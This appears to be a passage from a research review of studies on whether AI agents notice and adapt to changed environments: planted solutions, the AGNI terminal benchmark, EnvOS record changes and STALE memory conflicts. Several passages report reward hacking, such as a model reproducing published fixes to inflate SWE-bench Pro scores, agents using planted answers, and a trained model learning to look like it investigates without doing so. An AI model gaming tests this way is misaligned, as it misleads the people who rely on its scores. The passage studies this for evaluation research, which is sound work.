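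Reluctance to cheat is a less convincing explanation of the April results. In the classified runs, agents rarely wrote that they preferred their own approach, though written reasoning is an imperfect guide to motives. GLM-4.7 also used the solution in half of its Terminal-Bench runs but almost never in AppWorld, and a general objection to cheating should have applied equally to both. However, agents could have read the order to investigate every file as permission to use the solution on Terminal-Bench. All three Terminus prompts also included the instruction to complete the task "all by yourself", which was meant to stop agents asking the user for help but could also discourage copying.

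Engländer and colleagues argue that if agents were deliberately avoiding planted solutions, more reasoning would not lead them to use the solutions more often. This does not follow, because a model that hesitates to use a solution can reason further and decide that using it is acceptable. After a warning about vulnerabilities, Gemini 3.1 Pro considered whether running a planted solution would be an exploit, then decided that it was legitimate problem-solving. To test whether agents avoid solutions deliberately or overlook them, researchers could state in the prompt that the agent may use anything it finds, without mentioning a solution.

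### Looking for answers that ought to exist

The newest models sometimes search for existing solutions. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports an audit by Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. Cursor examined 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of bugs that developers had already fixed. In 57% of the runs, the model found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. When Cursor blocked access to the web and to the projects' later history, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of the earlier Opus 4.6 fell by less than one point.

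This makes it hard to argue that current agents overlook ready answers. But an agent that searches for a published fix already expects one to exist, so finding it is not a surprise. Another of Cursor's runs is a better example of surprise. An agent tried to reproduce a bug reported in 2019 in a program called jq, but the bug did not appear because the installed copy was newer than the fix. From this unexpected result, the agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem, a fact that was not in its context, and it changed its plan and began searching for the solution.

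Solution injection gives an agent no comparable opportunity. The solution file is in the folder from the start, so it can conflict only with a general expectation that tasks don't come with their answers. An agent with no memory of earlier steps could react to it just as well as one that tracked every file, so even an interaction rate of 100% would be little evidence of persistence.

For the same reason, the results don't settle whether agents are curious in a stricter sense. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) propose calling agents curious only if they predict how the environment will respond, improve those predictions through interaction, choose actions for what they expect to learn, and keep the improvement beyond the context. They cite Engländer and colleagues as evidence that current tool-using agents don't improve their predictions from what they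 observe. But solution injection doesn't measure predictions, and an agent could open the file just to finish the task sooner.

The researchers could test what the agent remembers by adding the solution file after the agent has listed the folder. A second listing would then include a file the agent had not created. An agent that kept track of the folder would have reason to ask where the file came from, even if it did not want to copy the answer.

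## Terminal tasks with a broken assumption

An agent that ignores a planted solution can still finish its task in the usual way. In September 2026, Singh and colleagues introduced AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), which makes the usual way fail by breaking an unstated assumption behind a successful run. AGNI keeps the same goal and the same grader (the program that checks the result).

In one task, the agent must start a server in the background, train a small statistical model and register it. In successful runs, the agent launches the server with nohup, a standard command that keeps a program running after the user logs out. In the altered version, a script of the same name intercepts the command and blocks the launch, but the agent can still launch the server directly. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini read the launch log, traced the problem to nohup and started the server without it.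 In another, the same model kept trying commands that used nohup and never got the server running.

### How AGNI builds and checks a task

AGNI uses GPT-5.5 for every step that needs a language model. GPT-5.5 makes eight attempts at each original task, and AGNI drops the task unless at least one succeeds. GPT-5.5 then reads these runs and a reference solution, and lists their assumptions about what the agent will observe, which tools it can use, what it may do and how commands behave. For each kind of assumption that applies, it proposes five changes. Starting from successful runs is important because terminal tasks have many possible solutions, so a change chosen at random might affect none of them or make the task impossible.

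GPT-5.5 then builds an altered environment for each promising proposal and writes an adapted solution. The result has to pass these checks in order:

1. The adapted solution passes the grader in the altered environment, so the task is still possible.
2. The original solution fails there, so the change matters.
3. GPT-5.5 makes eight new attempts without being told of the change, and at least one succeeds.
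4. The successful runs differ from those in the original environment in the way the change should produce.
5. Every successful run shows the agent adapting to the change, and no run shows reward hacking.

The grader decides the first three checks. The other two depend on GPT-5.5's reading of the runs, so they are only as reliable as its judgment.

Singh and colleagues used AGNI to build three test sets. ET-eval has 140 tasks from Endless Terminals, a collection of generated terminal tasks. TB-Lite has 118 tasks from a collection suited to smaller models, and TB-2 has 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.5 rated how likely each change was to occur in practice and gave 72% of them at least 4 out of 5.

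### Base, novel and disclosed versions

Each task has three versions. The base version uses the original environment. The novel version has the same instructions but the altered environment. The disclosed version adds a note stating the change. If P is the share of attempts that succeed, then

adaptation gap = P(base) − P(novel)

disclosure gain = P(disclosed) − P(novel)

recovery fraction = disclosure gain ÷ adaptation gap

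On ET-eval, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 97.0% of base attempts and 74.5% of novel ones, an adaptation gap of 22.5 points. On TB-2, it fell from 88.8% to 79.7%, a gap of 9.1 points. The recovery fraction, which is the share of the adaptation gap closed by disclosure, ranged from 59.2% to 82.1% across models on ET-eval. For GPT-5.5, that range corresponds to a gain of 13.3 to 18.5 points, so it must have succeeded in roughly 88% to 93% of disclosed attempts.

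The table shows the results for all seven models, with five attempts per task and at most 32 turns per attempt. The "share lost" is the adaptation gap divided by the base score.

| Model | ET-eval base | ET-eval novel | Gap | Share lost | TB-2 base | TB-2 novel | Gap | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 23% | 88.8% | 79.7% | 9.1 | 10% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 34% | 75.9% | 46.6% | 29.3 | 39% |
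| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 19% | 73.8% | 61.4% | 12.4 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 17% | 66.0% | 54.0% | 12.0 | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 63% | 28.0% | 13.3% | 14.7 | 53% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 51% | 40.0% | 16.6% | 23.4 | 59% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 63% | 21.1% | 6.9% | 14.3 | 68% |

The gap can mislead when the base score is low, because it can't be larger than the base score. On TB-2, Mistral-Large-3's gap is about half of GPT-5.4-mini's, but its success rate fell by two-thirds, compared with about two-fifths for GPT-5.4-mini.

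A high base score does not ensure a small gap, because it reflects only how well a model does while its assumptions hold. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a base score almost eight points below GPT-5.5's on ET-eval but matched it when an assumption was broken. GPT-OSS-120B had a higher base score than Grok-4.20 but scored lower with a broken assumption. Still, the four models with the highest base scores on ET-eval also lost the smallest shares of their scores, so competence and adaptation are related.

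### Tasks chosen with particular models

GPT-5.4-mini has the sharpest drop among the strong models, but Singh and colleagues used it to choose the test tasks. They ran it and a weaker model, Ministral-14B, on the candidate tasks and sampled tasks with low, medium and high losses. If GPT-5.4-mini had small losses on most candidates, this sampling would have over-represented the tasks where its losses were larger. The reversal between GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20 is more reliable evidence because neither model was used to select tasks.

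GPT-5.5's scores are uncertain for a different reason. A novel task entered the set only if GPT-5.5 solved it at least once in eight attempts. A task that GPT-5.5 solves 10% of the time has a 57% chance of passing this filter (1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57), and one it solves 30% of the time has a 94% chance. The filter therefore removes many of the tasks that are hardest for GPT-5.5, but not tasks that are hard only for other models.

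AGNI's changes target assumptions from GPT-5.5's own runs, but this puts GPT-5.5 at little special disadvantage because other models rely on much the same things. Between 91% and 99% of novel runs touched the altered component, depending on the model and test set, and at most 2.7% of any model's successful runs avoided it. AGNI also discards any change that GPT-5.5 overcame without adapting, which probably makes its results look better. This makes it more impressive that Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched GPT-5.5 on the novel ET-eval tasks.

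### Whether the novel task is simply harder

A lower score in an altered environment may have nothing to do with violated expectations. In one TB-Lite task, the agent has to repair pip, the program that installs Python packages. The novel version adds a setting that stops pip from searching for packages, so the agent has two faults to fix instead of one. Even an agent with no expectations about pip would find the novel version harder.

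The disclosed version helps separate these explanations because it involves the same extra work. Disclosure recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, so extra work cannot explain most of the loss. The remaining 28% persists when the agent knows what has changed, and extra work is the likely explanation for much of it.

However, the recovered part measures more than noticing. The note also gives the agent the diagnosis, lets it plan around the change from the start and saves some of its 32 turns. It may also make the agent more careful in general. An equally specific note about a harmless feature of the environment would show how much of the gain comes from extra care.

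### From evidence to diagnosis to revision

To find where agents went wrong, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label every step of the novel ET-eval runs. An agent may interact with the altered component, observe evidence of the change, recognise that the evidence is unexpected, diagnose the cause and revise its approach. Evidence counts as observed if it appears on the screen, but as recognised only if the agent treats it as odd. A revision counts only if it gets past the obstacle.

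GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs. But GPT-5.5 diagnosed it in 78.5% of runs and produced a working revision in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. As Singh and colleagues emphasise, the two models differed almost entirely in what they did after recognising the change.

GPT-5.5, by contrast, failed mostly because it didn't recognise that anything was wrong. It missed the change in 19.4% of runs. Once it had recognised a problem, it nearly always got past it, and the share of runs that reached revision was only 3.1 points lower than the share that reached recognition. For weaker models, better diagnosis would help more.

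Revisions also succeeded more often after a diagnosis. GPT-5.5 completed the task 96% of the time when it revised its approach after diagnosing the cause, and 68% of the time when it revised without a diagnosis. For Grok-4.20, the figures were 64% and 20%. Some of this difference may exist because changes that are easy to diagnose are also easy to overcome.

Weaker models were more likely to repeat a failed approach. Grok-4.20 did so at least once in 40.7% of runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. After one repeat, Grok-4.20 repeated the approach again on the next step 45% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4-mini rarely started repeating itself, but once it did, it continued half the time. This repetition resembles the perseveration in Ye's tool-switching test.

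When GPT-5.5 assigned the labels, it had access to what the change was and whether the run had passed. It was instructed not to infer intermediate stages from that information, but it could still have mistaken a vague remark for a diagnosis because the run succeeded. The labels also depend on what agents wrote, and agents don't always write down what influenced them.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a useful comparison because two people checked each label on its failed runs. It studied 1,794 runs by seven models from 2025 on unaltered Terminal-Bench tasks, and 1,184 of those runs failed. Half of the failed runs contained the decisive error by step 7, half were beyond recovery by about step 12, and half showed no visible sign of failure until about step 16. Most decisive errors were epistemic, meaning they came from what the agent believed or how it used its information.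 Acting on an unchecked belief is therefore a common cause of failure even when nobody has altered the environment. AGNI makes one such belief false and records what happens next.

### The effect of more reasoning

More reasoning effort helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini's success on novel ET-eval tasks rose from 41.5% at low effort to 61.9% at high, and its gap shrank from 44.0 points to 32.6. GPT-OSS-120B's success rose from 22.2% to 35.3%, but its gap shrank by only four points because its base score rose too. Kimi-2.6's success was highest at medium effort, at 74.7%, and fell to 70.8% at high.

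Extended reasoning isn't necessary for adaptation either. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the smallest gap on ET-eval with its reasoning mode off. Reasoning can help an agent interpret evidence it has already seen, but the agent still has to run the command that would reveal the cause.

### Error messages and silent failures

Many of AGNI's changes produce an error message, such as "Operation not permitted" in the server task. As with the failing tools in Ye's test, an agent can respond to this message without having expected anything about nohup, so its response does little to distinguish world tracking from context consistency.

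*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how much error messages help agents recover. Nine models were given tasks that required chains of simulated tools. Some tools returned an explicit error, and others returned a well-formed but wrong result, such as a negative number of items in stock. In one pair of conditions, the fault was temporary and calling the tool again fixed it, so the only difference was whether the agent had to notice the fault itself. Agents recovered from 81% of the temporary errors but only about 28% of the temporary wrong results, even after a warning that tools might fail.

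The warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate on tasks with a temporary wrong result from 7% to 43%, compared with 71% when nothing went wrong. The model could therefore often detect bad results, but seldom did so unprompted. The warning also outlined ways to recover, so not all of the improvement came from detecting more bad results.

AGNI also includes failures that produce no error message. In one TB-Lite task, the agent counts the errors, warnings and information messages in a set of log files. The novel version stores the same text in a different encoding, so an ordinary search runs without an error and finds nothing. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini doubted the zero counts, inspected the raw bytes, identified the encoding and produced the right counts. In another, GPT-5.5 also doubted the zeros, but it repeated the search and eventually reported them. Doubting the zeros is better evidence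 of an expectation than responding to an error message, because nothing on the screen indicates a fault.

Singh and colleagues marked the changes that an agent can discover only by checking its results. Comparing the adaptation gaps between these changes and changes that produce errors would show how much of the measured adaptation depends on error messages.

Even the silent changes provide little evidence about persistence, because every change is in place before the agent starts, so the agent has no earlier observation of the changed part to remember or update.

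### Training on altered environments

Singh and colleagues also tested whether training can improve adaptation. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 8,000 tasks with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards runs that pass the grader. They then replaced half of the tasks with novel versions. In the "unpaired" set, the model saw only one version of each task, either base or novel. In the "paired" set, it saw both.

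They also tried ECHO, a method that Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, developed to make use of the terminal's responses. GRPO learns from the agent's actions and ignores the text that the terminal returns. ECHO also trains the model to predict that text:

loss = GRPO loss + 0.05 × average of −log p(each piece of terminal output)

The added term is the model's average surprise at the results of its own commands. In the table, "share kept" is the novel score divided by the base score on ET-eval. In the last two rows, the model also had to label each command's purpose as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Singh and colleagues call these labels meta-actions.

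| Training of Qwen3-8B | Base | Novel | Gap | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| GRPO, unaltered tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| ECHO, unaltered tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| GRPO, unpaired novel tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| GRPO, paired novel tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |
| Paired, with labels added only at the test | 61.3% | 32.6% | 28.7 | 53% |
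| Paired, with labels in training and test | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 | 59% |

Ordinary GRPO training raised the model's success rate but made it no better at keeping its successes when an assumption failed. Training on novel tasks more than doubled its score on those tasks and had little effect on its base score. The larger Qwen3-14B also improved, from 24.6% on novel tasks after ordinary GRPO training to 35.5% after paired training.

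Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) report a similar benefit for customer-service and shopping agents in *Learning to Act under Noise*. They trained the agents with unclear users and faulty tools in up to half of the runs, increasing the difficulty as the agents coped. After this training, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 36.4% of attempts on a retail test with similar disturbances, compared with 31.8% after the same kind of training without disturbances. Results on undisturbed tests also improved.

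### A habit of checking or a better model

These gains could come from a habit of checking or from a better model of the environment. An agent with the habit would read logs and inspect files whenever something failed, without knowing any more about how terminals work. An agent with a better model would have more accurate expectations, so it would notice more violations and explain them better.

The results with labels favour the habit explanation. Adding the labels only at test time raised the novel score by about three points. The trained model was unchanged, so it can't have learned anything new about terminals, and the labels only changed how it used what it already knew.

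The ECHO results favour the explanation that the agent has a better model of the terminal. Shrivastava and colleagues found that ECHO reduced Qwen3-8B's average surprise from 0.29 to 0.07 per piece of terminal output, measured on another model's runs at tasks like those in training. This means the probability it gave the correct output typically rose from about 75% to 93%. The improvement was smaller on less familiar tasks, and GRPO alone hardly changed the surprise. A model that Singh and colleagues trained with ECHO on unaltered tasks did nearly as well on novel tasks as models trained on novel tasks with GRPO. Learning to predict ordinary terminals therefore helped with terminals that behaved unusually.

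Singh and colleagues conclude from the size of the gap that neither GRPO nor ECHO training on unaltered tasks improves adaptation. That conclusion understates ECHO's benefit, since ECHO nearly doubled the share of successes that the model kept. But ECHO also made the model better at terminal tasks in general, which may have helped for reasons unrelated to expectations.

Attempts to train the habit directly had mixed results. One version rewarded the model for trying new fixes after a failure that it had labelled as needing diagnosis or revision. The share of failures soon followed by one of these labels rose from 31.5% to 88.2%, but the share of commands that failed also rose, from 17.0% to 41.2%, and success on novel tasks fell to 25.1%. The reward depended on labels and patterns of commands, not on whether the diagnosis was right, so the model could learn to appear to investigate without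 actually doing so. The best of the three rewards the researchers tried raised success on novel tasks by only one point over training with labels alone.

The model may also have learned the kinds of change AGNI tends to make. GPT-5.5 devised the changes in both the training and the test tasks, so a model that had often met replaced commands or hidden settings in training could check for them in the tests. TB-Lite's original tasks come from elsewhere, but AGNI altered those too, and the improvement on them was modest, from 2.7% on novel tasks after ordinary GRPO training to 5.0% after paired training. Training on some kinds of change and testing on others would be more informative. It would also help to measure how well models trained on novel tasks predict terminal output, since a better model of the environment should improve those predictions and a habit of checking would not necessarily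 do so.

In theory, adaptation can prove that an agent has a world model, but only if the agent adapts to a very wide range of changes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that is told how its environment has changed, as in AGNI's disclosed version. They prove that if the agent always does nearly as well as the best possible policy, its choices determine an approximate model of what causes what in the environment. The closer the agent comes to the best policy, the more accurate the model must be. The result also covers undisclosed changes, because an agent that copes without being told about a change could cope equally well when told, by ignoring the information.

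However, "always" here means under every local change to every relevant variable, and the proof covers only decisions that do not affect the environment. AGNI's agents constantly alter their environment, and each task tests only one change. An agent with a list of common remedies could succeed at many of the same tasks. An experiment closer to the theorem would make dozens of changes to a single environment, including unusual ones, and tell the agent about each in turn. An agent relying on a list of remedies should fail on changes the list doesn't cover, while one that understood how the parts of the environment depend on one another should handle nearly all of them.

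## Information that changes after the agent has read it

AGNI alters the environment before the agent starts, whereas *EnvOS* (October 2026) tests what happens when a record changes after the agent has read it. Agents used a web browser to do office tasks in a simulated workplace with a clinic-booking portal, an insurance-claims portal, email and a calendar. Partway through each task, the software silently changed a record that the agent had already seen and still needed. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) studies a related problem that doesn't involve memory, in which the screen changes after the agent chooses an action but before it carries it out.

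### One clinic booking

In one run of an early version of the experiment, part of Claude Opus 5's task was to book Priya Sharma a flu vaccination at 15:00 on 20 August. The portal's sessions page listed the session at the Northgate Main clinic. After Opus 5 read this page and opened the booking form, the portal moved the session to another clinic, Riverside Annexe, without showing a message. The form still offered both clinics, and Opus 5 chose Northgate Main.

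The review page then showed the draft booking at Northgate Main, above a table listing the session's current location as Riverside Annexe. Opus 5 went back and changed its choice. In a matching run without the table, it booked Northgate Main. It could have found the new location in either run by reopening the sessions page. A simple script that reopened the page completed all ten bookings in that version of the experiment.

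At each step, the harness makes a new call to the model with only the task, the current page and a list of the agent's earlier actions, each with an optional memo of up to 300 characters. It doesn't include earlier pages, so after leaving the sessions page, Opus 5 could know the location only from its own memos and form entries. Some errors may be due to poor notes, because the model may write down a location without noting that it came from a page that could change.

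### Making the change and proving that it happened

The researchers define a perturbation by four parts:

ρ = (δ, τ, c, g)

The state change δ replaces the old location with the new one in the portal's database. The trigger τ is the agent's first request for the booking form after the portal has sent the agent the old location. The disclosure channel c determines what the agent later sees of the change, and the guard g prevents the change from happening twice. Because the state change and the disclosure are separate, the researchers can keep the change the same and vary only what the agent sees.

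Testers also have to prove that the old location reached the model before the change. If the session moved first, the agent would read the new location and book correctly without having anything to update. If the old page never reached the model, a fault in the harness might have caused a wrong booking. The portal therefore logs the pages it sends, and the harness separately records the text and images it gives the model, although neither record proves that the model took in the location.

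The researchers added these precautions after an early version in which the change never happened in 3 of 12 runs, because the trigger depended on the agent returning to a page. An agent that succeeded in those runs would have seemed to adapt when nothing had changed. The researchers now also test each task with scripts before any model attempts it. A script that rechecks the record must succeed, and one that relies on its first reading must fail.

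### What the agents did

The main clinic experiment ran each of 16 new bookings under three conditions. Before confirming, the agent saw nothing extra, a reminder to verify the location and a link to the session record, or the same reminder and link plus the current location.

In the insurance task, the agent approves a claim for

approved amount = min(amount claimed − deductible, current policy limit)

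One claim was for 4,006.22 with a deductible of 75, which leaves 3,931.22. The agent first saw a limit of 1,400, but the limit rose to 3,575 when the agent opened the approval form, so the correct amount rose to 3,575 too. The researchers ran ten such claims with and without the current policy record on the review page.

| Task | Model | Nothing extra shown | Reminder and link | Current value shown |
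|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic booking | Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance claims | Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance claims | Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance claims | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | not tested | 5 of 10 |

The reminder made little difference in the clinic task, and Opus 5 followed the link in only one of 16 runs. The agent's limit of 48 actions doesn't explain the 14 failures, because all of them ended in a booking at the old location.

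The success rates understate how well agents used the current value when they saw it. Of the 46 runs that displayed it, 40 ended in a booking or an approval, and all 40 used the current value. Sonnet 5's one failure was a formatting error in its final report, after it had approved the right amount. In all five of Gemini's failures, it reached its 40-action limit before approving anything. Gemini also received screenshots differently from the Claude models, so the table is not a fair ranking of models.

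Displaying the new value did not always work. In an earlier version of the clinic experiment, Sonnet 5 booked the old location in three of ten runs even though the review page's text included the new one. It had not opened the page's screenshot in those three runs, but it had in all six successful runs. Three failures are too few to establish that the screenshot mattered, but they show that an agent can receive a new value and still act on the old one.

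### Chance and the number of tests

The researchers compared conditions with a sign test, which counts only the tasks whose outcomes differed. Of the 16 bookings, 13 succeeded with the current location but not with the reminder alone, none did the reverse, and three had the same outcome in both conditions. If displaying the location made no difference, each of the 13 would have been equally likely to go either way. The probability that all 13 would go the same way is

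p = 2 × (½)¹³ ≈ 0.00024

The factor of 2 accounts for the possibility of 13 results in the opposite direction, which would have been just as striking. For Gemini, five claims succeeded only with the current limit displayed and none only without it, so p = 2 × (½)⁵ = 0.0625. This narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05, but the test cannot reach that threshold with fewer than six claims whose outcomes differ between conditions, even if they all favor the same condition. Gemini's result is therefore inconclusive and is not evidence that the display had no effect.

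Running many tests makes a false positive more likely. If none of the effects existed, 12 independent tests would have a 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. The researchers used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, until a result fails to reach the threshold. With 12 tests, the clinic result becomes 12 × 0.000244 = 0.0029 and remains significant. Sonnet 5's claims split 8 to 0, which gives p = 0.0078. This is the third-smallest value, so it is multiplied by 10 and becomes 0.078, which is not significant.

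Five of the 12 tests produced no usable result, and the researchers counted each as p = 1. If they had counted only the seven completed tests, the correction would have multiplied Sonnet 5's p-value by five, giving a significant result of 0.039. Counting every planned test is more cautious, but the researchers settled the list of 12 after they had the claims results, so the corrected result is not conclusive either way. Sonnet 5's rise from one success to nine on the same ten claims is still good evidence that the display helped it.

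### Whether the grading is reliable

These statistics depend on the grading software having judged each run correctly. During development, the researchers found 11 defects in their system, seven of which had already affected recorded verdicts on models. In one case, the software counted a usage-limit message as the model's failure. In another, an agent without memos failed a task in which nothing had changed.

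To look for remaining faults, the researchers tested the software on deliberately corrupted copies of run records. One might put the change before the agent's first sight of the old value. When GPT-6 designed the corruptions from the written rules alone, the software caught 24 of 26 and reached no verdict on the other two. A harder test used cases that a Gemini agent had designed and generated with its own program. The researchers ran that program without reading it. The software caught 25 of 39 corruptions, accepted 12 as valid and reached no verdict on two. It also rejected three of 16 valid records. A simpler program that checked only the raw logs caught four of the 39 corruptions.

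The researchers dispute 19 of the Gemini agent's expected verdicts, including one for a supposed corruption that left the record unchanged. Without the disputed cases, the software caught 25 of 29 corruptions and accepted two others as clean. These figures are probably too favourable, because the researchers raised their objections after seeing the scores. Neither these figures nor the original ones are an error rate for the experiment, since real runs don't contain deliberate sabotage.

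To test their software, the researchers deliberately edited a run so that the policy page still showed the old limit after the database had changed, and the software accepted it. This fault could have led them to blame an agent unfairly, because an agent shown the old limit would fail even if it checked again. They searched all 48 counted claims runs by the two Claude models and did not find the fault. A separate program agreed with the outcomes of all 51 clinic runs, although it could not independently check whether each booking fitted the patient's calendar. A grading fault is therefore unlikely to explain a difference as large as 15 successes against two.

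### What success requires

An agent that remembers the sessions page perfectly still has the old location. If nothing else reveals the change, then to succeed the agent must also expect that records can change, and think a change likely enough to justify checking the page again. When a cup fills while a video model's camera is turned away, the model can infer the new water level from the pouring, but an agent in the clinic task has nothing from which to infer that the session has moved, or where.

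*ERRAND* (2026) provides a formula for how doubt about an unobserved record should grow. If q is the probability that the record no longer matches what the agent read, then after a further time Δ

q(t + Δ) = q∞ + (q(t) − q∞) · e^(−κΔ)

Here q∞ is the value q eventually settles at, and κ determines how fast it gets there. The formula is the prediction step of a belief update for a record that switches between two values. Suppose a session moves between two clinics, staying at each for 1,000 hours on average. Then q∞ is 0.5 and κ is 0.002 per hour. An agent that has just read the location starts with q = 0. After 30 days, q is about 0.38 and the agent should certainly look again, but after 90 seconds q is only about 1 in 40,000.

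The delays in the experiments were much closer to 90 seconds than to 30 days. In the claims runs by the Claude models, the limit typically changed about 20 seconds after the agent last saw it, and the agent approved the claim about 75 seconds after that. An agent with realistic expectations about clinics could reasonably decide not to check again. Opus 5's score of 0 out of 16 is therefore poor evidence that it lacks a world model. The score does show that the agent is unsafe to use where records change often or mistakes have serious consequences.

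*ERRAND* also distinguishes deliberate rechecks, which use up actions, from the confirmation an agent gets without extra actions when its task happens to take it past a record. In the clinic experiment, following the link was a deliberate recheck, while seeing the displayed location required no extra action. This may be why the link helped so little, but the display also showed the old and new locations side by side, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

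Opus 5's perfect score on the claims looks like better evidence that it expects records to change. Without the display, it reopened the policy page after the change in all ten runs. Nothing on the screen had revealed the change, so Opus 5 couldn't have been reacting to it. It also reopened the page in two of three control runs in which only an unrelated policy had changed, which suggests that it was checking as a routine.

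The instructions may explain why Opus 5 checked again in the claims task but not in the clinic task. The claims instructions specify the policy limit "as it stands when you approve", so the agent needs the value at the time of approval. The clinic instructions state only that the sessions page lists where each session runs. But the wording is not enough by itself, since Sonnet 5 had the same instructions and reopened the page in only one run without the display, and Gemini did so in none. Adding similar wording to the clinic task would show how much it affects Opus 5.

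When the current value is displayed, an agent only needs to use the newest text. The researchers showed this with a script that copies whatever limit is on the screen and never compares it with the amount claimed. The script got none of the ten claims right without the display and seven right with it. A sign test on these results gives p = 0.016, so even a program with no model of the world would appear to benefit significantly from the display.

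The script failed on three claims in which the new limit was higher than the amount left after the deductible, so copying the limit gave too large a payment. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 got all three right with the display. This shows that they calculated the payment instead of copying a number, but they could do that without remembering the old limit. In the clinic task, the draft and the current location were on the same page, so an agent could notice the mismatch by checking whether its context was consistent. The gain from displaying a value is therefore good evidence that agents can use a correction, but little evidence of persistence.

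### Changes that a conversation only implies

A change can also be implied by something the agent has already read. The agent then doesn't need to look anything up, but it must work out that an old belief no longer holds. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 400 scenarios in which a user tells an assistant one thing and later mentions something that undermines it, without ever stating that the earlier information is out of date. Unrelated conversations fill the rest of the history, which is up to 150,000 tokens long.

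In half of the scenarios, both remarks concern the same fact. For example, a user gives Seattle as their home, then later talks about arranging the utilities at a new Portland apartment. In the other half, a change in one fact affects another, as when a user says they cycle to work every day and later mentions a broken leg. An assistant can notice the first conflict by comparing the two cities, but to notice the second it has to know that people with broken legs can't cycle.

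Each scenario has three questions. The first asks directly whether the old belief still holds, for example, whether the user still cycles to work. The second assumes the old belief is true, for example by asking for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third asks for help that depends on the current situation, such as a commuting plan for the week, without mentioning that situation. A second AI model marked the answers and agreed with human judgments 95.8% of the time.

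| Conflict and question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same fact, direct question | 92.0% | 76.0% | 35.0% | 30.0% | 91.0% |
| Same fact, false premise | 30.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 78.0% |
| Same fact, request for help | 71.0% | 39.0% | 29.0% | 11.0% | 32.0% |
| Related fact, direct question | 69.0% | 42.0% | 9.0% | 9.5% | 89.0% |
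| Related fact, false premise | 14.0% | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 75.0% |
| Related fact, request for help | 55.0% | 23.0% | 17.0% | 1.5% | 43.0% |
| Overall | 55.2% | 31.3% | 15.7% | 8.7% | 68.0% |

When both remarks concerned the same fact, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the outdated belief 92% of the time if asked directly, but challenged the false premise only 30% of the time. The history was the same in both cases, so the model could often draw the right conclusion from the evidence but did not do so unprompted. Asking whether something is still true also hints that it might not be, much like the reminder in *EnvOS*. The hint may help more here because the evidence is already in the context, whereas in the clinic task the agent had to find it.

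The low scores on false premises may exaggerate the problem. A person with a broken leg may still want a maintenance plan for a bicycle, so an assistant that provides one may not have forgotten the injury. Some of the implied changes are also less certain than the scoring requires. In one scenario, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat. The assistant should conclude that the user has moved, but the user could equally be travelling. This objection is weaker for the requests for help, since someone with a broken leg clearly shouldn't receive a plan for cycling to work.

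Chao and colleagues also examined when models connect the two remarks. In two Qwen models, they measured attention, the weight a model gives to one piece of text when it processes another. Attention from the final question to both the old and new conversations was clear, but attention from the new conversation to the old one was weak. This suggests that the models did little to revise the old belief when they read the new information, and addressed the conflict only when a question made it relevant, though attention is only a rough guide to what a model computes. In Tang and colleagues' box experiments, the model similarly worked out a box's contents only after the question.

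Dedicated memory software doesn't necessarily solve the problem. LightMem, which stores facts from conversations and retrieves them later, raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to only 17.8%. When new evidence arrived, the software found the conflicting older memory among its three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but flagged only 3.3% of these older memories for updating. For questions with a false premise, it retrieved the new evidence 77.5% of the time, but without any indication that this evidence replaced the old belief, and 99% of the answers in those cases were still wrong.

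Chao and colleagues then built CUPMEM, which revises its memory as each conversation arrives. It looks for old beliefs that the new information might affect, even indirectly, and decides whether to keep each one, replace it, or mark it as outdated or unknown. CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score to 68.0%, above that of the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. It in effect adds the updating half of persistence to the software around the model. But it scored only 32% and 43% on the requests for help, so recording that a belief was outdated did not ensure that the assistant planned accordingly.

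All 400 scenarios contain a conflict, which favours any system that readily discards old beliefs. Adding scenarios in which the old belief still holds after the later remark, such as when someone who takes the bus to work sprains a wrist, would show whether CUPMEM detects real changes or assumes them too readily.

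## Separating world tracking from context consistency

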